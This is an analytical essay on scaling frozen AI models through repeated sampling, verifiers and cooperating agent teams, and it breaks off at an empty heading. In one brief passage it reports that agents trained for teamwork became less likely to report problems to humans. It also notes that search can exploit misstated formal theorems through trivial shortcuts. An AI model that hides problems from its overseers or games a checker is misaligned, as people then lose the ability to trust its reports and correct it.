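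Newer models have since solved most of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Fable 5 on the corrected version of the problems that GPT-5 had attempted. On Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, Fable 5 scored 88%, while Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which is too few to explain even half of the rise from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, so most of it came from better models, which a freeze would rule out.

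The harness also affects p. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved in any run. It was also the only system with web search, which could supply obscure results that the problems required. Under the looser readings of the freeze, new tools could still make some problems solvable.

### What training does to coverage

Reinforcement learning makes a model's usual successes more frequent but can make its rare ones even less frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), it raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, at 256 attempts. Given enough attempts, the base model (the version before reinforcement learning) solved more problems than the trained one.

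Later work found that reinforcement learning can either raise or lower coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave two models the same kind of mathematical training and then 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME. Coverage rose from 23 problems to 25 for Qwen and fell from 20 to 18 for Gemma. After training on both mathematics and code, Qwen solved 12 programming problems that the base model had never solved, but failed on 22 that the base model had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to how training affects problems of different difficulty. A model does better on easy problems by concentrating on the approach it already uses most, but it needs to keep trying several approaches on problems at the edge of its ability. Training on a finite sample of attempts can commit it to a wrong one.

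After a freeze, developers would still have the earlier versions of their models as well as the finished ones. For a task where a computer can check every answer, an earlier version might be the better one to run 100,000 times. Researchers have tested this only on fairly small open models, and the leading companies don't publish their models' coverage before and after reinforcement learning.

### Voting and scoring

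When nobody can check the answers, the simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which picks the most frequent answer. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and spreads the rest thinly over dozens of wrong ones, a large vote will almost always be right. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among ten attempts will sometimes be right, but a vote among 10,000 almost never will.

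Voting makes a model more reliable on problems where the right answer is already its most common one. It raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 83%, but its gains run out early. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried voting and two methods based on a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. On more than half of the problems, the model had produced a right answer that these methods failed to select. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, so it works poorly for programs, designs or essays.

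Choosing the answer with the highest score fails for a different reason. Each new attempt may produce a right answer, but it may also produce a wrong one that the scoring model scores very highly. Iyengar shows that as attempts accumulate, accuracy converges on the reliability of the very highest scores, which varies a good deal. A score that combined many weak verifiers reached 86% to 93% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with about 81% for language models that judged each answer as right or wrong. On the GPQA science questions, the combined score reached only about 43%, less than a single call to one of those judges.

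### The ceiling on resampling

Many systems generate answers until a verifier, which judges each one separately, accepts one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a proof that methods with a verifier make better use of extra compute than methods without one. But any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers sets a limit on accuracy.

Let t be the chance that a right answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. Each attempt is right and passes with probability p·t, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·f. In every other case the verifier rejects it and the system tries again. Once an answer has passed, the chance that it is right is

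accuracy = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make the accepted answer more trustworthy.

Suppose every right answer passes (t = 1) and one wrong answer in fifty also passes (f = 0.02). The accepted answer is then right about 85% of the time if the model is right in one attempt out of ten, but about 5% of the time if it is right in one attempt out of a thousand. The table gives the ceiling for other values, with t = 1 throughout.

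| Chance that one attempt is right (p) | f = 20% | f = 2% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 91% |

The same formula is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to (1 − p), and passing the check multiplies them by t/f. With t = 1 and f = 0.02, the factor is 50, which is enough if the model is often right but far too small if it is right once in a thousand attempts. For 95% of accepted answers to be right in the second case, the verifier could accept only about one in every 19,000 wrong answers. Problems with a very small p, where repeated sampling could help most, therefore also need the most accurate verifiers.

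A low t, which means the verifier rejects many right answers, does much less damage than a high f, which means it accepts many wrong ones. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects nine right answers out of ten still gives perfect accuracy, though the system needs ten times as many attempts. More compute can supply those attempts, but it can't make up for a high f.

### Weak models and imperfect tests

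Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in programming. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few tests per task. The original tests served as the verifier, and much more thorough tests that other researchers had written for the same tasks served as the standard for correctness. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

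The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinitely many attempts. One task was to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

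They then gave each system one point for a right program and took points away for a wrong one that had passed. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a large enough penalty for errors, it was best to make no attempts.

The reason is that a rejected attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard for the model. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts right, and the other 42% as hard, with 13% right. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, the task is 83% likely to be hard, and a program that passes on the second attempt is right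 only 58% of the time. On the third attempt the figure falls to 42%, and from then on the programs that pass are wrong more often than right.

These experiments used small exercises, models from 2024 or earlier, and tests written by people. For some models, such as Code Llama, wrong programs built up much more slowly, and Stroebl and colleagues could not find out why. The formula still holds in any field where f is above zero.

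Better models don't necessarily make f smaller. Iyengar measured f directly on HumanEval and found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, which seems to show the opposite, because they counted wrong programs as a share of accepted ones, while f counts accepted programs as a share of wrong ones. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass the tests, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10% of the time, about 97% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right, compared with about 88% of Vicuna-7B's. Anyone who upgrades the model should measure f again.

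### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Iyengar mainly asked how to divide a limited budget between more attempts, other models and more checking. Iyengar's method tries every option on a small set of tasks with known answers, estimates p, t and f, and picks the division with the highest predicted accuracy. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

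The best amount of checking depended on how many attempts the agent could make. On repairs to real software, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems in one attempt. When a language model filtered out repairs it rated as likely to be wrong, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the filter rejected good repairs and the agent had no second try. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

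Very cheap compute would push this policy further. If a verifier gives scores, people can raise the passing mark until it rejects nearly everything, provided that wrong answers disappear faster than right ones. Cheap compute can buy accuracy in this way until it reaches the reliability of the highest scores. Asking more judges is less dependable. Nine calls instead of one raised accuracy on GPQA by up to 4.8 points but made almost no difference on the 500 MATH problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. (Copies of one model share many errors of this kind.)

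### Which kinds of work have a good verifier

How much a frozen model could gain from millions of attempts depends mostly on f, which differs enormously between kinds of work.

Formal proof comes closest to f = 0. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails, so a mathematician can ignore a million failed attempts and keep the one that passes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection by Google DeepMind and others, provides 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean as targets, 1,642 of them open conjectures.

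Even with a perfect checker, p can still be too small. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%). Each system had only one attempt of up to 72 hours per problem, so the score is weak evidence of what a thousand attempts would achieve. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 now have solutions, with or without AI, so at least some of the problems GPT-6 Astra failed to resolve were solvable.

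A proof checker also can't detect a misstated theorem. If a mathematician means "every positive number" but writes a formula that also includes zero, the statement may become trivially false, and an agent can refute it in one line without addressing the intended question. Every copy of the agent works from the same faulty formula, and a search over many attempts will tend to find a shortcut like this before a hard proof. People who build collections of formal problems therefore have experts write and review the statements. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematics into Lean so that the checker can be used more widely, but the translation then needs its own verifier.

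Software tests run quickly and take little compute, but they can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from real projects can reject valid solutions because they were written for one particular change. Of 122 programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that rejected some programs listed as correct. These false rejections lower t, so they mainly require more attempts.

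Wrong acceptances are the larger problem. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human work. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, while others broke something else or did not fix the fault. The agents could not respond to the reviews, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But an agent that resamples until the tests pass would still miss problems the tests don't check for.

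Some tasks produce a measured score instead of a verdict, such as the running time of a program or the error of a forecast. Attempts can then be compared by score, so nobody has to recognise a perfect answer. Random measurement error makes the winner look better than it is. If 10,000 programs are equally fast and each timing is off by about 1%, the apparent best will look almost 4% faster than the average, but timing the leaders again soon corrects this. A score that omits part of what people want is a harder problem. Stroebl and colleagues cite earlier work in which continuing to raise a stand-in score eventually made the true results worse.

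Judging a research plan or a legal argument usually takes an expert, whose judgement is slow and unreliable. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they saw, although the projects had adopted all of them. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 candidates would need about 1,700 hours. Language models can judge the candidates instead, but in Iyengar's data a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers to the MATH problems and 50.7% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by less than two.

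When ideas can only be checked by real-world tests, the number of tests matters more than the number of ideas. Suppose a company can run ten drug trials at a time, each trial takes five years, and each drug has a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 40%, by the same formula as for coverage, with k fixed at ten. A million more candidate drugs would not let the company run more trials. They would help only if they let it choose better drugs for those ten trials. If each chosen drug's chance of working doubled to 10%, the chance of at least one success would rise to 65%.

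## Agents that divide work and share results

When agents work independently, much of what each one learns is wasted. If one agent spends an hour finding out that an approach fails, 99 others may each spend an hour finding out the same thing. Agents that can communicate can do better by splitting the task, or by all working on the whole task and sharing discoveries as they go. For example, agents building a web shop might split the task, with one writing the payment page and another the catalogue. If the agents are instead all looking for the cause of the same crash, one that finds the memory is fine can tell the others so they don't have to check it.

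Splitting works only if agents can complete the parts separately. Sharing works only if they can tell which discoveries are worth adopting.

### Splitting a task until every part is easy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest theoretical claim for splitting. In his method, called amplification, someone answering a hard question puts easier questions to copies of themselves. Each copy can do the same, until the questions are simple enough to answer directly. Christiano named the ideal system with unlimited copies HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The hypothesis behind it, factored cognition, is that enough short, separate pieces of thinking can do any task that one mind could do by thinking for a long time. Christiano proposed amplification as a way to train safe AI. A new model would learn to imitate the whole tree of copies, and copies of that model would then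 form a more capable tree. Under a freeze, people could not train the new model, but they could still run the tree.

Such trees grow quickly. If every agent asks b questions and there are d levels below the top, the number of agents is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

If each agent puts ten questions to new agents, a tree with six levels below the first agent contains about 1.1 million agents, although questions and answers pass through only six levels in each direction. Very cheap compute could make that many agents affordable, but errors are a harder problem. If every answer has to be right and each agent errs once in a million times, the whole tree is right only about a third of the time.

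In principle, the claim holds for anything a computer can do. A program consists of simple steps, and an agent that can follow a rule can carry out one of them, so enough agents could run any program, even one much more intelligent than they are. But someone would first have to write that program, and running it this way could take more agents than any budget allows. In practice, the agents would have to find a way to split the problem that needs a feasible number of them.

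Experiments have mostly tested cases where people already knew how to split the task. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a script to supply the easier questions that each problem was split into. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving 20 discs from one peg to another takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model voted for a single move, and the system made more calls until one option was far enough ahead. It made every move correctly. This shows that voting on small steps can keep errors down over a very long task, but it provides little evidence about insight, because the prompt already contained the strategy.

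In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) studied a task closer to ordinary intellectual work. They had a language model answer questions about scientific papers by working through a series of smaller questions. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. People again designed the breakdown and fixed it whenever they found a step that went wrong.

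Critics of amplification, among them the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that a large organisation of ordinary thinkers can reproduce the work of an exceptional one. Someone who discovers a connection between two fields of mathematics has usually spent months on both, and the discovery depends on ideas formed during that time. An agent that sees only a small part of the problem may never form those ideas. The agent at the top can't just ask for the connection, because choosing the right smaller questions requires some idea of where it lies. A defender can answer that agents can write down a half-formed idea, with examples, and let others develop it. Nobody has shown how well this works on problems that depend on a new concept.

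The objection is weaker for frozen models than it was for HCH, because an agent can now work on its part for hours, so the parts no longer have to be tiny. Splitting a problem fails only if its central insight requires more material than one agent can handle in a run and also can't be conveyed in notes.

### Where splitting helped and where it hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and the same total number of steps. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and combines their results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them or picking the best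 one, so these teams lack the main advantage of repeated attempts.

The first version of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and reported that the centralised team improved on the single agent by 80.9% on a set of financial analysis tasks. A later version covers 260 combinations and adds two software benchmarks. Its finance result is almost the same, with success rising from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In the team, one agent could read regulatory filings while others followed the news or the company's accounts. The single agent had to cover these sources in sequence and did not research them far enough.

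But teams did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, a benchmark of planning tasks in the game Minecraft. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative drop of 39% to 70%. One task was to make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents had little to do, because the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can see the inventory, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

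The effects were smaller on the other benchmarks. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on the web, while independent agents did 35% worse. Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing real software. Across all six benchmarks, adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical model behind this threshold explains little more than a third of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

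The equal budgets make this a fair comparison for someone who pays for compute, but they exaggerate how much a team would lose in the thought experiment, because each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. If compute were almost free, one member could do the whole planning task alone and the team could use its result, so the team need not do worse than a single agent. It still wouldn't gain from splitting a task that can't be usefully divided.

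The study's most widely repeated finding, that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times while an orchestrator held the figure to 4.4, needs a correction. Kim and Liu described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Kim and colleagues explain in the later version of the paper that both figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. When they instead divided a team's rate of failed tasks by the single agent's, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams without a check on their members' work do make more errors, but not 17 times as many, which would be impossible on PlanCraft because the single agent already failed 43% of the time.

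### Passing on discoveries during the search

Cooperation can help with some tasks even when nobody can split them in advance. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same goal, with no assigned roles and no orchestrator. The agents shared a set of files, including a log where they could add findings, failures and evidence but not delete anything. To claim an approach, an agent created a numbered folder, called a slot, and declared how its plan differed from those already claimed. The computer prevented two agents from claiming the same slot. A scoreboard listed measured results with instructions for reproducing them. Agents were prompted to adopt another's approach only if its result was clearly better, and even then to keep one variation of their own.

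The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it solves less than 1% of the games alone, which leaves room for improvement, whereas GPT-6 Astra already does well on them. Teams of three solved 4.6% of the games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Matching the team of three would take 13 independent agents, and matching the team of five would take 33.

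In one game, LP85, none of 64 agents working alone cleared every level, but teams of five did so 65% of the time. Having five tries instead of one can't explain the difference. Even if a lone agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate that 64 failures leave plausible, at least one of five would succeed only about 21% of the time. Giving one agent five times the usual number of actions didn't help either, as it got past even the early levels in at most 10% of trials.

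These averages depend on very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once, and Sonnet 4.6 solved none of the other 21, whether its agents worked in teams or independently. Teams of five reached more levels than independent agents in 18 games and fewer in seven. The ratio of 33 to 5 therefore reflects a large effect on a few problems near the edge of the model's ability, and it would be unwise to apply it to a model's work in general.

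### Why sharing can beat many more attempts

Park and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose a task consists of m stages, a verifier confirms each stage, and agent i needs time X_ij to get through stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage. In a team that shares each success, everyone moves on as soon as any one agent gets through, so

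T_independent = min_i Σ_j X_ij and T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij.

In this model, the team is never slower than agents working independently, because it uses the fastest agent's result at each stage, whereas independent agents need one agent that is fast overall. If each agent completes stages at an average rate λ and their searches are independent, a team of k takes m/(kλ) on average to finish m stages, so doubling the team halves the time.

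In Epoch AI's example of a ten-step proof, a model gets each step right half the time. If five agents work independently, the chance that at least one completes the proof is about 0.5%. If a proof checker can confirm each step and all five agents continue from any step that passes, the chance that at least one gets a given step right is 97%, and the chance of completing the proof is 73%. Independent agents would need more than 1,300 attempts to do as well. Sharing can therefore make a problem solvable when a single run has only a tiny chance of success, provided that the difficulty comes from a long series of manageable steps. If the chance of getting one particular step right is close to zero, agents that share results will get stuck there too.

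The same pattern appeared in longer work. In one task, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces into a small rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three reached a score of 0.945 in three hours. The best of 60 agents working alone reached 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894. In the winning team, the first agent had the idea of placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow and barely improved the score. The second agent read the message about the idea, wrote a fast version without looking at the first agent's code, and raised the score past 0.90. The third then counted contact with the sides of the rectangle as well.

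Park and colleagues also had a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents compress a program that recognises handwritten digits, while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or better. After 96 hours, the team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the smallest known human solution. One idea in the final program came from a version that had already fallen behind the team's best. The agent that wrote that version combined it with another agent's design. Independent agents cannot combine designs this way, however many are run.

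### When nobody can measure progress

Agents can see how they are doing on all three of those tasks. They can see when they clear a level of a game, and they can submit a packing program or a compressed file for a score as often as they like. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, mostly provides the official result only at the end. On one task, the checks available during the run confirmed that a program had found a solution to an equation, but not that it was the particular solution the task asked for.

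Two agents that communicated did no better on these tasks than two that worked independently. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, a communicating team of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The last two figures differ by only one or two tasks, too few to show that communication did harm. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because the official grader effectively picked the better of their two results, while the team had to settle on one. In ordinary use, someone would have to choose between the two results without the grader.

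Without a reliable signal along the way, agents have no confirmed progress to share, so m is 1 in the simple model. Worse, they may abandon a good approach for a bad one that looks convincing, or all follow the same idea, in which case five agents search little more than one would. Park and colleagues think this is why earlier experiments, in which models debated an answer with nothing to check it against, often found no benefit. The quality of the verifier therefore limits both how much people can gain by choosing among finished attempts and how much agents can build on unfinished ones.

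Agents looking for weaknesses in software can search different places and share what they find. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the research by 冷眸 (2026), the coordinated agents found 266 flaws with about 27 million output tokens, while agents assigned to separate parts of the code found 21 with about 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 flaws were in places that the uncoordinated agents had not been told to search, and in the places that both groups searched, each flaw took about the same number of tokens to find. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups. In this case, coordination mainly led agents to search more widely and specialise, rather than making each token more productive.

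### More agents on a fixed deadline

Most of these teams were small. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a harness for much larger teams and tested it on the five hardest tasks of ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The original programs include the video converter FFmpeg and the programming language PHP, and the largest has 2.8 million lines of code. Every agent received the same instructions. Each one read what the others had done, claimed a piece of work, completed and tested it, merged it into the shared version, and then started again. If two claims overlapped, the agents resolved the overlap by messaging each other.

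With GPT-5.6 Sol and six hours per task, a single agent's programs passed 19.3% of the tests on average. Eight agents reached 20.7%, 32 reached 26.5% and 128 reached 28.8%. Zhan and colleagues tested up to 1,024 agents on one task, the document converter pandoc. The pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so the last four points took eight times as many agents. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

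The larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, 32 agents within an hour and eight agents within an hour and a half, while a single agent had not reached 30% after two hours.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from cooperation, because every team had the same six-hour deadline. A team of 128 therefore had 768 agent-hours, and Zhan and colleagues did not test a single agent working for the corresponding 32 days or 128 agents making separate attempts. Rebuilding a large program is also unusually easy to divide, since one agent can work on reading web pages while another works on writing PDFs. The results are good evidence that more agents achieve more in six hours on this kind of work. The much larger teams that developers have since put to work on open research problems are better evidence on whether many agents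 could eventually do anything that one agent never could.

### What coordination costs

Communication takes tokens, time and space in an agent's context. Agents use some of these at the start to plan, divide the work and read one another's messages, before they have achieved anything. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, and in the compression task, the team trailed for about an hour. When Park and colleagues gave five agents a fifth of the usual number of actions each, the team did worse than one agent with the full number, because no member could explore far enough to find anything worth sharing. This early overhead matters less with larger budgets.

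Coordination time also grows with the team. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 28 pairs for eight agents and more than half a million for 1,024. Suppose each contact takes up a share c of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, each agent spends a share c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. At c = 5%, a team of 21 would have no time for anything else. If agents communicate only along a reporting tree, the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n, which never exceeds 2c, or 10% in this example. But an agent near the top may have many more contacts than the rest, which would make it a bottleneck.

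*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of working time spent on coordination in teams that had learned to work together. A lead agent, called the CEO, could hire up to eight specialists. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, and the growth fit the formula for a tree-structured team much better than the formula for a fully connected one. The large teams that scored highest spent about 15% to 20% of their time on coordination, and teams that spent much less or much more scored below average.

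*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study in which agents developed applications together, found another sign that teams have an optimal size. Agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and each used more as teams grew beyond that. Token use doesn't measure an application's quality, so a larger team could still produce a better one.

Cheap compute would make the extra tokens affordable, but it would not enlarge agents' contexts or remove the delay when work cannot continue until another agent replies. Kim and colleagues point out that teams also lose information, because a single agent has its whole history at hand, while members of a team know only what the others chose to write down. Adding agents increases the amount of work that each message has to summarise.

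Coordination is harder still when agents answer to different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups who shared something such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everybody, and some teams stalled as they grew. Having a designated leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders. Both remedies change the harness, which people could still do under the loosest reading of a freeze.

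### Whether cooperation has to be trained

If agents cooperate well only after training for it, a freeze would keep their teamwork from improving, just as it would their other skills. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI predicted that such training would replace the elaborate prompts then used to assign agents roles and set how many helpers they started. It expected large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context, but thought most economically valuable work was of this kind.

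Zarov and colleagues trained a single model, Avalon-M1-Mini (120 billion parameters), to play the CEO and all the specialists. During training, every member of a team received the same reward for the team's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel. The researchers then tested a single agent and a team with up to eight specialists on 16 benchmarks. The team did better on 12 of them, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher.

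Two further comparisons show where that gain came from. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had used as many output tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked independently, and the same model then chose one of their answers. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team of up to eight specialists | One agent, same tokens as the team | Best pick from eight independent agents |
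|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding facts online (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Changes to software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the same gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from doing more work, which one agent could have done alone. The independent agents scored within a point of the team on average. They were clearly better than the team at finding facts online, where at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and the right answer is easy to recognise. They were clearly worse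 at professional work, where a task has several parts that all need doing.

The team's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent took with equal tokens, and in just over half the time the independent agents took. An olympiad proof took 48 minutes instead of 132. To make these times comparable, Zarov and colleagues recalculated them from the agents' logs as if every agent wrote 50 tokens a second, following a method in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The independent agents were slower than the team because someone had to wait for the slowest of the eight to finish and then read all their work.

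This seems to conflict with the results on LP85, where one agent with five times as many actions did far worse than a team of five. The likely reason is that extra work helps a lone agent only while it still has useful things to try. On a professional assignment, it can move on to the next part. In an unfamiliar game, it may settle on a wrong idea of the rules and stay stuck on it, and then another agent with a different idea helps more than extra moves. So when time doesn't matter, a team is most useful on problems where single agents get stuck.

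It is less clear whether the training was necessary. Zarov and colleagues put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same harness. With each model, a team scored lower than a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Averaged over all 16, the team scored 2.7 points lower with Nemotron and 5.2 points lower with Inkling. NVIDIA had trained Nemotron from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, so the difference between those two must come from their later training. But Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that Nemotron and Inkling may have had trouble with the unfamiliar harness rather than with cooperation.

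Stronger models have cooperated successfully in harnesses built outside the companies that trained them. Sonnet 4.6 did so in the experiments by Park and colleagues, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in teams of up to 1,024 agents. In the larger teams, agents began to choose reviewers who knew the relevant code, and they agreed on a new way to merge work when the old one kept failing. Nobody outside those companies knows how much training in teamwork these models had already received, but models frozen today would start with a good deal of skill at working together.

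Anthropic found a limit to dividing work among agents in August 2026. Its agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool, with a clear request and result, but had trouble when they had to work together as long-term colleagues of equal rank. Training changed this kind of behaviour in Avalon-M1-Mini. As training went on, the CEO agent more often hired a lead engineer, who wrote the core of the program while others tested and reviewed it. The share of plans that divided a program into components fell from 71% to 36%, and the share of teams whose members reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. In some tests, the trained agents also became less likely to report problems to humans. A harness could instruct a frozen model to organise its work around a lead engineer and reviewers, but nobody has yet tested whether such instructions would give Nemotron or Inkling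 what Avalon-M1-Mini gained from training.

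## Why copies of one model count for less than their number

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however well they cooperate. Suppose a model estimates a cloud's weight a hundred times too low because it has learned a wrong figure for the water in a cubic metre of cloud. A second instance has the same weights and usually receives nearly the same prompt, so it will probably start from the same wrong figure. Random sampling shifts each estimate a little, but a thousand estimates will still cluster around the wrong value.

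*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. For two different models, the correlation was about 0.6. Subtracting a model's average error on each question removed almost all of the correlation between its answers. The correlation therefore came from what the model itself got wrong about each question, not from the instances influencing one another.

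Agents also conform when they read one another's answers. In one experiment with small models on maths problems, 51% of pairs of agents gave the same answer before discussion and 78% did afterwards. Conforming usually helped the individual agents, which switched from a wrong answer to a right one about 18 times as often as from right to wrong. But it also removed much of the variety that makes another agent's answer useful.

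### Effective team size

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago: ten interviews in one household say less about a city than ten interviews in ten households. If N answers each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance:

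N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so any constant correlation above zero puts a ceiling on the team.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers would gain almost nothing, even if compute were free. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the first ten agents provide more than half the benefit of ten thousand.

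### The Ringelmann law

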